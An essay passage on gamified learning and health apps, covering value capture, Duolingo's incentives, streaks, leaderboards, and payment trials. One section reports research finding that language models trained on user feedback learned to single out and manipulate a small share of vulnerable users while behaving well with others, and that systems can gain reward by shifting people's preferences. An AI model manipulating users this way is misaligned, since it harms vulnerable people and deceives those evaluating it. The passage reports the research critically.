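The argument relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people arrive at specific goals. They try a goal for a while, notice whether living by it leaves them engaged or bored and miserable, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale, and it made him wretched. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he began to come home happy. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would not have made that adjustment.

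Institutional metrics are designed to be hard to adjust, because an institution needs its numbers to mean the same thing everywhere. A Fitbit owner, for example, can't change what counts as a step. Nguyen compares adopting such a metric to clicking "agree" on a software licence, where the user does consent, but only to the whole package.

AI-designed schemes mostly don't answer this objection, even though they can give every user a different target. Software that sets Victor 6,000 steps and his neighbour 9,000 has personalised the number, but both men are still working towards a step count, and neither set his own target. A coach that asked Victor every few months what he wanted from exercise, and changed what it counted in response, would come closer to answering it.

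Nguyen isn't sure whether capture harms autonomy. He argued that it did in an early draft of his paper, but gave up that argument after reading philosophers who stress how much even autonomous people take their values from others. In the published version, he argues from well-being instead, saying that people live better with values that fit them. For autonomy, the important loss is probably that people stop checking whether their goals serve them. Joan can take her goal from an app and remain autonomous if she keeps checking. A company disrespects her autonomy if it profits from her not checking and designs the app to keep her from doing so.

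### When capture helps

Ridge (2021) argues in *The Value of Value Capture* that a crude value is better than an accurate one for some people. He imagines someone for whom moderate drinking would be ideal, but who is at high risk of alcoholism. Each drink is pleasant and adds only a tiny risk, so each looks worth having. But if each drink carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of disaster reaches about 50% after 700 drinks.

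Such a person does better to believe that she must never drink. This is false as a judgement about what would be best for her, since the occasional glass would be fine, but it is the right value for her to live by. Ridge thinks the case against capture conflates these two senses of having "the wrong values". Nomo, an app for people in recovery, counts sober time to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone. If it captures its users, it helps them by crowding out subtler thoughts about when a drink might be all right.

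The argument applies wherever single lapses are harmless but many together do harm, as in much of what tutors and health coaches do. It hardly matters if Victor misses one tablet or Joan skips one evening. But the argument supports a rule such as "practise every day" much better than it supports "collect as many points as possible", which does nothing to stop Joan from spending every evening on easy reviews. Ridge also wants people to reconsider their rule when they learn something relevant. If Victor's blood sugar is dangerously low, he should ring his doctor before taking the next tablet, and a scheme that counts this as a failure has made the rule too rigid.

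Ridge was replying to Nguyen's 2020 book, *Games: Agency as Art*. In the 2024 paper, Nguyen says outright that value capture isn't always wrong and that value capture trades fit for efficiency, so Nguyen and Ridge probably agree about the drinker.

In the same book, Nguyen called Duolingo "a particularly good case of autonomy-enhancing gamification" (quoted in Ridge), because he saw learning a language as a clear and simple target that a designer can turn into game-like goals with little loss. I think this is half right. Progress in a language is easier to test than wisdom or health, and standard scales exist for it. But people want different things from a language. The 15 learners interviewed by Hadi Mogavi and colleagues had reasons that included business, migration, family, romance and travel, and reading menus takes different skills from working in an office. More importantly, Duolingo's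 points don't measure proficiency. A Guardian reviewer quoted in The Common Reader's *Our Gamified Lives* spent a whole holiday repeating one 30-second lesson in Japanese characters and "learning nothing".

### What Duolingo aims at

Duolingo is a useful case because it has to tell investors what it is trying to maximise. In a February 2026 shareholder letter (Duolingo, *Form 8-K/A*, 2026), chief executive Luis von Ahn announced a change of strategy. Until then, he writes, the company had increased its income per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction for people who don't pay, such as more advertisements and prompts to subscribe, which he believes slowed growth. Duolingo would now put "teaching better and user growth" first, at an estimated cost of more than $50 million in bookings (roughly, sales) in 2026. It aims to reach 100 million daily users in 2028, up from 52.7 million at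 the end of 2025.

Duolingo's daily user count has since risen to 64.9 million in the third quarter, 29 percent more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). The article also reports that Duolingo set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on reaching a daily-user goal in the fourth quarter. So the staff are in an incentive scheme too, with daily users as their score. Value capture can happen to groups as well as individuals, and this is one way it might start.

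Duolingo runs hundreds of A/B tests a week to improve its app, giving different users different versions. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports von Ahn's statement that these tests have mainly improved retention. Pulse 2.0 reports that a record 84 percent of current daily users came back the next day in the second quarter.

Much of this is good for Joan. She sees fewer interruptions than she would have under the old strategy. Duolingo is also adding speaking practice for everyone, which Joan needs for her in-laws. It is moving its AI conversation feature, Video Call, into a cheaper subscription that reaches about ten times as many learners. Sanders reports that a call used to cost the company about 30 cents and now costs well under one cent.

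The $50 million shows that Duolingo will give up money to gain users, but not what it would do if a harder lesson taught more and drove users away. The Next Web's *Duolingo beat every estimate Wall Street had* (2026) argues that the game elements are the real product, because AI models can now produce lessons on demand but rivals can't easily copy a daily habit. That is a journalist's interpretation, and von Ahn would presumably answer that people have to keep coming back to learn.

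### What its learners learn

Duolingo does measure learning with standard proficiency tests, and the results are good. In *Finishing half of B1 on Duolingo comparable to five university semesters*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 340 adults who had completed seven units of Spanish or French and used no other learning tool. Their reading and listening were comparable to those of university students after five semesters. Jiang reports in *The Effectiveness of Duolingo English Courses in Developing Reading and Listening Proficiency* that learners who finished the basic English material scored one sublevel above the course's target. Duolingo also found that about half of the Spanish and French learners whose speaking it tested could at least hold simple conversations on everyday topics.

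The company produced most of this evidence. It published the 2021 report itself, and Jiang is one of its learning scientists. Duolingo also cites what it calls an independent study in Colombia, in which learners improved in all four language skills over a semester while university students of English did not. Outside criticism has had some effect. The University of Sheffield's *The power of language apps in a multilingual world* reports that Duolingo invested heavily in its listening practice after research by Dr González-Fernández found that it could be better.

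I care more about who took the tests than who paid for them. The reading and listening studies tested people who had reached a certain point in the course. The results are useful evidence of what Duolingo can do for someone who gets that far, but such people are probably keener and more able than other users. The 64.9 million daily users include everyone who did one easy review to keep a streak. To connect the study results to the user count, the company would need to test a random sample of new users a year later, including those who had quit, and publish learning results from its A/B tests alongside retention.

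### Who gets the help

A reward signal also determines whose goals count when help is scarce. Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, studied this with 679 daily smokers and vapers who were preparing to quit. A chatbot gave them activities, such as picturing their future selves, in up to five sessions. Between sessions, each person had a 20 percent chance of being randomly chosen to get an encouraging message from a human coach. People who had received a message earlier reported slightly more effort on their activities.

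The researchers then fitted a learning algorithm to these data and used simulations to see who would get messages. Its reward signal was the effort that people reported on a scale from 0 to 10. Effort was a proxy for preparation, which was itself a proxy for the aim of quitting, and the study didn't measure quitting. In the simulations, average effort settled at 6.32 if nobody ever got a message and 6.97 if everybody always did. The algorithm's policy reached 7.08 because it withheld messages from some people who already thought preparation important but lacked confidence or didn't care for human feedback.

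When messages were scarce, maximising total effort led the algorithm to favour people who were already doing well and wanted feedback. People who were struggling gained less from a message, so they got fewer. The 449 participants who answered a final questionnaire would have given more messages to those who had waited longest and those likely to make the least effort without help, and one wrote that the people who need the most help should get it first.

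Albers and colleagues could push the algorithm towards such principles by changing its reward signal, but the principles conflicted. Smokers who were doing badly often did not want human feedback. Respecting their wishes therefore means giving less help to the people who most need it, while putting the neediest first means sending messages to people who would rather not have them. I would respect the refusal and repeat the offer later, since someone who turns down a coach in a bad week may feel differently in a better one. Every setting of the algorithm still involves this choice, and the original reward signal left out the smokers' views on it.

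### Gaining by changing what people want

In the smoking study, the algorithm scored better partly by changing what people cared about. When messages were expensive, it tended to send them to confident people who did not yet think preparation very important. Albers and colleagues suggest that this is because a message makes preparation seem more important, and people who think it important make more effort later. This seems fine here, since the participants had joined a programme to prepare for quitting, but an algorithm could raise its score the same way with people who had not asked to be changed.

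Suppose Joan's app has daily use as its reward signal. If it teaches her the Spanish she came for, she opens it four days a week. If it instead fills her first two weeks with leagues and easy wins, she finds them silly and opens it only three days a week, but by the third week she cares about her rank and starts opening it every day. Over ten weeks, teaching Spanish yields 40 days of use and the leagues yield 62. An algorithm that maximizes use over one week will therefore teach her Spanish, while one that maximizes use over ten weeks will get her to care about her rank.

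A simple contextual bandit usually scores each message by what happens soon afterwards, so slowly changing her tastes would do little to raise its score. But long A/B tests can change people's tastes without any planning algorithm. A team that tries many features and keeps those that raise daily use after ten weeks will tend to keep features that change what people want, whether or not anyone on the team intended it.

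By week ten Joan may say that she loves her league. Her approval is poor evidence about it, just as Mary's was about her health plan. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem by modeling a person whose preferences change over time and a system that can influence the change. Methods that assume fixed preferences can give the system an incentive to shift those preferences in ways the person would not want. The paper compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for instead, and each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Making the system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem.

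A cautious rule that let software serve only the wishes Tess has today would prevent it from helping a bored 13-year-old come to like maths, which good teachers often do.

An operator who looks only at average satisfaction can miss harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

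For adults, a workable test is whether they would have agreed beforehand to be changed in this way. The smokers had more or less agreed, and Joan would probably have laughed at the idea of caring about a league. Tess can't judge in advance what it would be like to enjoy algebra, so her school needs other evidence. It could hide the points for two weeks and see whether she still wants to know how a problem comes out.

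## Points, leaderboards and streaks

Tess's points show her whether an answer was right, count towards her next level, and give her teacher a total to look at. If her school hid the points for two weeks, she would lose all three. If she then practised less, the school wouldn't know which one she had missed, or whether it was worth bringing back.

### How each element motivates

At their simplest, points are quick feedback. A pupil who earns ten points for solving an equation knows straight away that her method worked, whereas she might wait two days for a marked worksheet. *Gamification is not just fun* explains that immediate feedback helps learners adjust their approach in time. Points provide this feedback only if they depend on how well the pupil did, rather than on whether she opened the app.

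The same ten points can also feel like pressure. *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with cognitive evaluation theory, which is related to self-determination theory. A reward is informational if the student sees it as evidence of her competence, and controlling if she sees it as a way to make her do the task. According to the theory, informational rewards strengthen her interest and controlling ones weaken it. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, and other researchers dispute that tangible rewards generally do harm.

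Levels give a sense of progress by dividing a long task into short ones. Someone with 200 exercises left in a course may be only three away from the next level. Leaderboards add comparison. A pupil's rank depends as much on other people's results as on her own, so she can improve every week and still slip down the table.

A streak motivates people through the fear of losing it. Designers can create the same fear with points by giving them out in advance and taking some back after each missed day, as several health trials have done. This approach relies on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

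### What happens in classrooms

Researchers usually report the effect of gamification as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the gamified and ordinary groups divided by the spread of scores. In *Exploring the impact of gamification on students' academic performance*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues pooled 22 experimental studies conducted between 2008 and 2023 and found an effect of 0.78, enough to lift an average student above 78 percent of the comparison group. The mandatory Khan Academy sessions in Tennessee, by contrast, raised maths scores by less than 0.1 over a year. Badges are unlikely to help learning ten times as much as regular practice does. Some of the gap is probably because short studies with tests written around the lesson tend to find larger effects than studies that use state exams.

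Some of the averages also come from a biased selection of studies. *Gamification in Asynchronous Online Learning* (Treve, 2026) covers 28 studies of courses that students take in their own time, and reports average effects of 0.41 for achievement and 0.52 for motivation. But Treve excluded articles with statistically non-significant results, which biases both averages upward.

Recent studies find that gamification improves students' motivation, but they differ on which kind. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* combines 31 studies of schoolchildren and reports an overall effect of 0.65, with a larger effect on extrinsic motivation (doing something for a separate outcome, such as a prize) than on intrinsic motivation. *Gamification enhances student intrinsic motivation, perceptions of autonomy and relatedness* (2024) found gains in intrinsic motivation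 and perceived autonomy, but minimal impact on students' sense of competence. That last result is some evidence against the view that points work mainly by showing students how well they are doing. The gain in perceived autonomy is welcome, though students can feel more autonomous without having more say.

The most useful review for Tess's school is *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education* (Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), which covers 45 studies with 4,345 students. Eleven of the studies had the control groups and statistics needed for a pooled estimate, in which gamification raised motivation by 0.38 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.66). Only four of the 45 studies reported negative effects.

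The results behind that average vary widely. About 81 percent of the variation between estimates is beyond what chance would explain. The variances that Ratinho and colleagues report imply that true effects have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one in five is below zero. So a school that picks a gamified maths programme at random has a fair chance of lowering the kind of motivation it wanted to raise.

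When Ratinho and colleagues dropped the studies that scored 60 percent or less on a quality checklist, the effect shrank to 0.11, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.58. That interval is too wide to tell whether the effect is useful or harmful. They call the result consistent with their main one because the intervals overlap, but an interval this wide would overlap with almost anything. The effect on engagement is even less certain, since they found too few controlled studies with validated measures to pool. *Does gamification improve university learning?* (Valencia-Arias, Jimenez Garcia and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that there is no uniform effect at universities, though it includes full educational games.

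The best-known study to find harm is *Assessing the Effects of Gamification in the Classroom* (Michael Hanus and Jesse Fox, 2015), which followed two university classes through a semester, one of them with badges and a leaderboard. Students in the gamified class became less motivated and less satisfied over time than the others, and their lower intrinsic motivation was associated with lower exam scores. The study compared two whole classes, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. But unlike many other studies, it lasted long enough for the badges to stop being new.

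*The role of gamification in sustainable teacher education* cites Hanus and Fox, who note that benefits can fade as the novelty wears off, and warns that its own six-week trial may have measured students when they were most enthusiastic. Some evidence suggests that novelty isn't the whole explanation. *Effectiveness of Gamification Interventions to Improve Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior*, a meta-analysis of programmes for children and adolescents, found that those lasting more than 12 weeks did better than shorter ones. However, the effect was small (0.14), and points systems may keep working better for exercise than for algebra.

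The classroom evidence is mildly reassuring that points in general leave a student's own motives intact, but it is little guide to any particular product. Tess's school would learn more by asking its own pupils in October and again in March.

### Who loses on a leaderboard

Ratinho and colleagues tested whether competition explained the bad results. They found almost no difference between competitive and non-competitive designs, but with only 11 studies they could easily have missed one. Bai and colleagues found that rewards for outperforming other students were associated with better academic performance when the rewards were small and did not count towards grades. This evidence is also thin, because only two of the 16 studies they reviewed compared gamified classes with and without tangible rewards.

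An average is a poor guide to a leaderboard's effects because someone always ranks last, so a leaderboard can't help everyone equally. Ratinho and colleagues describe a study in which persistently low rankings and hard-to-earn badges reduced engagement, and another in which competitive elements gave already motivated pupils less reason to work. In a third, leaderboards motivated some students but reduced others' sense of autonomy. If the class average rises, a teacher might not notice the pupils who stopped trying.

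Duolingo's leagues show what this looks like for adults. When Hadi Mogavi and colleagues studied the app, it randomly placed learners in groups of 30 each week, ranked them by points, promoted the top and demoted the bottom. One member might be learning the Japanese alphabet while another revised French grammar. A forum user complained of being demoted from the highest league after scoring 800 points in a week. The app presented that week as a failure, even though the learner had earned more than twice the 350 points needed to meet a goal of 50 a day, which Duolingo's own settings described as "extreme".

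Hadi Mogavi and colleagues identified two groups of reasons people gave for chasing points at the expense of learning. Some users took responsibility for what they did, and wanted to win, treated the app purely as a game, or had a grudge against it. One interviewee, angry about a change to the points rules, paid for a hacking tool. Others felt pushed by the design of the leagues, a compulsion to collect things, or what everyone else was doing. One user in a group full of suspiciously high scores decided to cheat "just once" to avoid demotion, and then lost control of the cheating.

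The harm went beyond wasted evenings. One user practised until three in the morning and strained his or her wrist and shoulder. An interviewee who had cheated to advance in the Chinese course found that he got most answers wrong without cheating, and lost confidence that he could learn the language at all. Others blamed themselves for weeks. Such cases appear to be a minority, since only around 21 percent of the material concerned misuse even though the researchers had gone looking for it. But Duolingo has so many users that a minority of them is still a great many people.

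Enjoying competition is not a weakness in itself, and many people join leagues because they like them. But this design does badly on the question about exploiting weakness, because a learner who has met her own goal still faces demotion unless she does more of whatever earns points. This pressure also seems likely to lead to value capture, because a learner who ignores her rank is still told every week that she is falling behind.

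Ratinho and colleagues recommend that teachers limit competition and reward personal progress and cooperation. Their pooled data don't show that this works better, but the advice is still sensible, because comparing a pupil's work with her own from last month gives her feedback without requiring anyone else to lose.

### Walking for points

The evidence from patients is better. *Effect of gamification, financial incentives, or both to increase physical activity* (Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports BE ACTIVE, a year-long trial that followed people for another six months after the games and payments stopped. Its 1,062 participants were 67 years old on average and had heart or artery disease or a high risk of it. They all got a Fitbit, chose how much to raise their daily step goal, and were then randomly assigned to one of four groups.

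Healio's *Paid incentives, games boost daily steps for people at high risk* (2024) describes the rules of a step-count game. Players lost points each day they missed their goal. They got a daily text with their score, and a friend or relative they chose got a weekly email. The payment group received $14 in an account each week and lost $2 for each missed day. A third group had both the game and the money, while the control group got only daily texts and a Fitbit.

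| Group | People | Rise in daily steps over the year | More than control during the year (95% interval) | More than control in the next six months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 151 | about 1,400 | | |
| Game | 304 | 1,954 | 538 (186 to 890) | 460 (82 to 838) |
| Payment | 302 | 1,915 | 492 (140 to 844) | 328 (−50 to 706) |
| Game and payment | 305 | 2,297 | 868 (516 to 1,220) | 576 (199 to 954) |

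The control group, which got no game and no money, still added about 1,400 steps a day to a starting average of 5,000. This figure comes from subtracting the other groups' reported advantages over the control group from their gains. Some of the rise may have happened anyway, since people could join only if their count was low, and unusually low counts tend to rise. But it suggests that a step counter and a goal people choose themselves can get them walking a good deal more without any points.

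When Fanaroff presented the trial at a conference, he said that 1,700 more steps a day should be associated with 1.2 years of extra life. That estimate relies on observational studies, in which people may walk more because they are healthier. The 1,700 steps also include the whole increase since the start of the trial, most of which the control group achieved too. The game itself added about 540 steps a day, or roughly five minutes of walking.

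After the year ended, the group given both the game and the money kept a clear lead over the control group. The game-only group's lead shrank a little and no longer met the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were making several comparisons. The payment-only group's lead was uncertain. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity*, a meta-analysis of trials in heart patients, found much the same pattern, with about 700 extra steps a day during the programmes and a smaller benefit two and a half months later.

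These follow-ups are direct evidence on whether incentives damage people's own motives. If the points had replaced the walkers' own reasons for walking, we would expect them to walk less than the control group after the points ended, but none of the groups did. The trial measured steps and not enjoyment, so some patients may have kept walking out of habit while liking it less, though they had signed up to form a walking habit.

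BE ACTIVE does well on the other questions too. The participants volunteered, picked their own increase and could see exactly how the scoring worked. The designers deliberately used loss aversion, but they did so openly and in support of a goal each person had chosen, which is closer to correcting for a weakness than exploiting one. The money raises a separate question, because $14 a week is worth more to some participants than to others, and the American College of Cardiology's *BE ACTIVE* (2024) reports a median income below $50,000.

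A trial in younger people combined more game elements and produced much larger effects. In *A Gamified Mobile Health Intervention to Promote Physical Activity*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 160 students at Yantai University in China the same watch, app and exercise targets for eight weeks. Half also joined teams of 20. Each week the teams earned between 10 and 40 points according to their rank, and the most active members earned extra points for their team. The researchers published individual and team rankings every Sunday.

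The students in teams averaged 10,356 steps a day, compared with 8,242 for the others, and 71 minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise, compared with 43. They also had slightly lower scores for depressive symptoms at the end. These differences show the effect of the whole scheme, although Yang and colleagues argue that they show what gamification adds, because both groups had the same technology and targets. The top tenth of students won 400 yuan, about $56, and the scheme also offered certificates, volunteer hours and help towards academic credit, so nobody can tell from this trial how many of the extra 2,114 steps came from the points.

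The researchers say they supported autonomy through self-selection and personalised goals. Yet they assigned students to teams at random and gave everyone the same minimum targets. A student who would rather have run alone could publicly let down 19 teammates, and this pressure may well have been part of why the scheme worked. The final tests took place a week after the competition ended, so it is unclear whether anyone kept running without a team.

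### Taking tablets for points

Victor's insurer might reasonably hope that a game that gets people walking would also get them to take their medicine. Fanaroff, Clark and colleagues tested this in *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence* (2026). Their patients were on blood-pressure tablets and statins and had recently been without a supply much of the time. Everyone got a blood-pressure cuff and a daily text asking whether they had taken their tablets. The gamification group also signed a pledge and started each week with 90 points.

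Patients lost 10 points for each day they didn't report taking all their tablets, and 10 for each of the two weekly blood-pressure readings they didn't send. Those with at least 70 points left on Sunday went up a level, and the rest went down one. They began in the middle of five levels so that they would have something to lose from the start. A friend or relative got a weekly summary, and the patient's doctor got a monthly one.

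The game ran for 14 weeks and had no detectable effect. Over those weeks and four weeks of follow-up, patients in the game group reported taking their blood-pressure tablets on 80.4 percent of days and their statins on 79.6 percent, against 79.1 and 78.6 percent in the control group. Pharmacy records showed no significant difference either. Diastolic pressure, the lower of the two blood-pressure numbers, was worse in the game group by 4.7 points, but this may be chance, because patients took their own readings and the trial had many outcomes.

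The trial enrolled only 43 of a planned 84 people, too few to settle the question. The published interval for blood-pressure tablets, from −1.2 to 3.9 percentage points, makes the result look more precise than it is. The researchers had planned for adherence to vary between patients by about 18 percentage points. With 21 or 22 people in each group, the uncertainty would then be about 11 points either way. Given the pilot, a very large benefit is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

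Several things could explain why points helped with walking and not with tablets. A Fitbit counts steps automatically, but these patients had to answer a text every day. They lost points if they took their tablets but ignored the text, and could keep their points after forgetting the tablets by replying yes. The control group also got daily texts, which may already have helped people who simply forget. And, as Fanaroff and colleagues observe, points do nothing for a patient who can't afford the medicine or is worried about side effects.

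Staff contacted 608 eligible patients, offering up to $100 and a free cuff, and 287 said they weren't interested. The researchers suggest that a successful programme would need lower barriers, perhaps including automatic enrolment. Automatic enrolment could be defensible for a plain reminder, but it is harder to defend here because the scheme reports to the patient's doctor and would enrol many people like the 287 who declined. Their refusal is some evidence about whether they accept the goal, or at least this way of pursuing it.

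### Streaks

A streak is an odd measure of effort because a single missed day resets it. Two people might install the same Italian app on the same day. After 60 days, one has missed only day 40, so she has 59 days of practice and a streak of 20. The other started on day 40 and has practised daily since, so he has 21 days of practice and a streak of 21. He gets the app's congratulatory message for the longer streak, although she has practised on almost three times as many days.

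Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch's *On or Off Track* (2023) reports seven studies of how people respond when an app or log shows them their streaks. People whose log showed an unbroken streak were more likely to continue the activity than those whose log showed a broken one, even when both groups had done the same amount. Keeping the streak had become a goal in its own right. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for it, and less when they could repair it.

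A good part of a streak's power therefore comes from how the software displays it, and the company decides what counts as a break. Those choices can help users or hurt them. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues interviewed a Duolingo user who could study only at weekends. Every Monday evening the app warned him that his streak was about to end, because it had no way to count his steady weekly routine. He suggested a weekly streak, which would have suited him and cost Duolingo very little.

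Duolingo once required a learner to reach her daily points goal to extend her streak, so an ambitious goal put the streak at greater risk. The company later separated the two, so that a single lesson was enough to extend the streak. This helped learners, who could now set high goals without risking their streaks, but it also made the streak a weaker sign of learning and brought it closer to the company's own count of daily users.

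A streak freeze protects the count through a missed day if the learner has one ready, while a repair restores the count afterwards. The difference matters if the learner has to pay, because she can decide calmly whether she wants a freeze for her holiday, but she is offered a repair when she has just lost a 200-day streak and wants it back. Duolingo has sold repairs and also included them in its paid subscription.

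A company that sells streak repairs earns money when streaks break. Suppose that 1,000 learners a month lose a long streak and one in ten pays $3 to restore it. The company earns $300, and it would earn $600 under a stricter rule that broke twice as many streaks. But it also risks permanently losing the 900 learners who don't pay. One forum user's brother abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak. A company that depends on daily users may therefore do better by giving repairs away than by selling them. Joan also benefits from a free repair if she was learning something. If she was only keeping the streak alive, the repair helps the company but returns her to a chore.

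The case for streaks is that they give people an immediate reason to keep doing things whose benefits come much later, such as practising Spanish or taking blood-pressure tablets. Skipping these is pleasant or convenient in the moment, but people feel the loss of a streak right away. A streak is also a simple version of the firm rule that Ridge recommends against small lapses. Many people keep streaks without software by crossing off days on a kitchen calendar, and nobody would call that manipulation.

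The case against streaks is that the company creates the loss it then helps users avoid. Joan's Spanish is no worse when the counter resets, so her distress comes entirely from a number the company taught her to care about. She is like a patient whose insurer raises his copayment to offer him a discount, except that she loses no money unless she pays to repair the streak. The kitchen calendar is different because its owner decides what earns a cross, gets no warnings at bedtime, and can forgive herself a day in hospital without paying anyone.

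A streak that someone chose as an aid can turn into one she keeps only because she dreads losing it. On the third day, Joan can walk away with hardly a thought. By the three-hundredth, walking away has become hard, even though the app's terms haven't changed and she may have got what she came for months ago. People usually ask only at the start whether a scheme is easy to refuse, so they can miss this change.

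A fair streak would allow any lapse that doesn't undermine the real goal. Counting the days practised out of the last thirty would serve Joan better than a counter that resets to zero. A record that Victor can annotate ("skipped, low blood sugar, rang the doctor") would avoid penalising him for a sensible decision. These versions would probably motivate some people less, because they would be less afraid of breaking a streak.

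### Letting people switch the game off

Many users have asked for a simpler remedy, which is to make the game elements optional. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues found support for this in 157 passages of the forum data and in comments from all 15 interviewees. Some users pointed out that removing leagues and achievements would not affect the lessons. It is hard to see a good reason to refuse the request, at least from the learner's side. One interviewee said that the notifications were written as if she hated learning and was only there to compete, and that this was destroying her enthusiasm.

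Some evidence suggests that choice also makes games work better. *Advancements and challenges in methodological approaches for game-based health interventions* summarises ENGAGE, a trial of a walking game with 500 adults from lower-income neighbourhoods. The version that increased activity most let people choose their own step goal and start on it immediately. Bai and colleagues also list letting students choose their rewards as a good practice, though they base this on qualitative findings.

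None of this directly tests an off switch. Choosing a goal inside a game is different from leaving the game, and in BE ACTIVE every group chose its own goal, so the trial can't show what effect choosing had. There is little evidence on older patients. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *mHealth-Based Gamification Interventions to Promote Health Among Older Adults*, found only 11 studies, with 545 participants in total, and only four were randomised trials.

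To test whether an option to turn off the leaderboard helps users, a company would have to offer it to a random half of them and compare everyone who got the offer, including the many who never used it, with everyone who didn't. Users who turn the leaderboard off may be keener on the subject, or about to quit, so comparing them with users who leave it on wouldn't show the option's effect. The company should also measure what users learned or how they felt, since the option might help them even if it reduced daily use.

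People often adopt streaks because they don't trust themselves to keep going, so an off switch can defeat the purpose. If a user can delete her streak when she is tired at eleven at night, it won't keep her going that evening. The app could let her switch it off from the following Monday, which gives her time to change her mind and still leaves the decision with her, whereas hiding the setting deep in the menus only makes her give up looking for it.

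A switch would let Tess hide her points and streak from her own screen, which might be a relief if the numbers make her feel stupid. But she would know that her teacher still saw the totals. To give her some of the freedom that Joan has, the school would have to leave some practice unscored, so that she could try a hard problem and get it wrong.

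## Paying students to study and patients to take medicine

If Tess's school paid her for correct answers, she would have even less reason to try a hard problem and risk getting it wrong. Whether the money helped her learn would depend partly on what the school paid for.

### Sums, lotteries and deposits

The simplest scheme pays a fixed sum each time someone does the target behaviour. Like a streak, it gives people an immediate reason to do something whose benefits come much later. Vitzthum, Krüger and Weyh (2024), in *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees*, say people need such a reason because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens now. If this account is right, late payments should work less well. A school trial summarised in the Fordham Institute's *Better incentivizing student achievement* fits this prediction. Pupils did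 better on a test when offered $20 but not when offered $10, and rewards that arrived a month after the test made no difference.

A lottery pays larger sums to only some of the people who earn a ticket. People tend to overestimate small probabilities, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of $100 may appeal to them more than a guaranteed dollar. A deposit relies on loss aversion. In its strict form, people stake their own money and lose it if they fail, though researchers more often put up the money themselves, as in BE ACTIVE.

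Hayashi, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Versus Lottery Incentives for Promoting Engagement With a Cadence-Based Smartphone App*, compared a fixed sum with a lottery. Their app challenges people to walk 1,500 steps in 15 minutes. One version paid ¥70, about 50 US cents, for each success. The other gave a one-in-five chance of ¥350. Since 0.2 × ¥350 = ¥70, both have the same expected value, which is the average payment over many tries. Someone who succeeds four times in a week gets exactly ¥280 from the fixed version. From the lottery she gets one of these:

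| Winning tickets | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | ¥0 |
| 1 | 41% | ¥350 |
| 2 | 15% | ¥700 |
| 3 or 4 | 3% | ¥1,050 or ¥1,400 |

She still averages ¥280 a week, but in two weeks out of five she wins nothing. If she walks more for the lottery than for a certain ¥70 per walk, she either enjoys the draw or overestimates her chances. Suppose she treats a one-in-five chance as one in four. Each walk then seems worth ¥87.50, so the operator could cut the prize to ¥280 and the lottery would still look as good to her as the certain ¥70, though it would pay only ¥56 on average. As long as the two schemes pay the same on average, her mistake costs her nothing and may get her to walk, which is what she signed up for. If the operator cuts the prize, it profits from her mistake and so exploits a weakness.

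The trial enrolled 20 adults, who were to use each version for four weeks. They averaged 3.4 successes a week with the fixed sum and 3.7 with the lottery. With so few people, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.3 a week, nearly as large as the averages. Hayashi and colleagues kept the fixed version because it is simpler to run. It is also easier for a walker to check.

A scheme can pay for effort or for results. Paying for results, such as test scores, lets people work in their own way without daily monitoring. But they may not know how to get those results, which also depend partly on luck. Paying for effort, such as books read, makes it clear what to do, but somebody has to monitor it.

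### What Roland Fryer's schools paid for

The economist Roland Fryer has tried both. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports experiments in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago. About half the schools were chosen at random to offer payments. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) reports a later experiment in Washington. The last column gives the effect, in standard deviations, on tests that pupils were not paid for.

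| City and grade | What earned money | Average earnings | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | $2 per book, after passing a quiz on it | $14 | reading 0.01, maths 0.08 |
| New York, 4th and 7th | up to $25 (4th) or $50 (7th) for each of ten tests | $139 and $232 | between −0.03 and 0.06 |
| Chicago, 9th | $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C, every five weeks in five courses | $696 | −0.01 in both subjects |
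| Washington, 6th to 8th | attendance, behaviour, homework and other measures, up to $10 a day | about $547 in the first year | reading 0.15, maths 0.14 per year |

New York's pupils liked the scheme. When one school asked them to propose a school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when researchers asked pupils how they could earn more next time, the pupils talked about reading the questions carefully and not rushing. Nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. They wanted higher scores but didn't know how to get them, whereas second graders in Dallas only had to know how to read a book to earn their money.

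Fryer also considers other explanations. Pupils may be unable to make themselves study today for a payment weeks away, or may think test scores depend too much on luck. Scores may also depend on good teaching, which pupils can't supply. However, payments in New York did not work consistently better in classes with stronger teachers.

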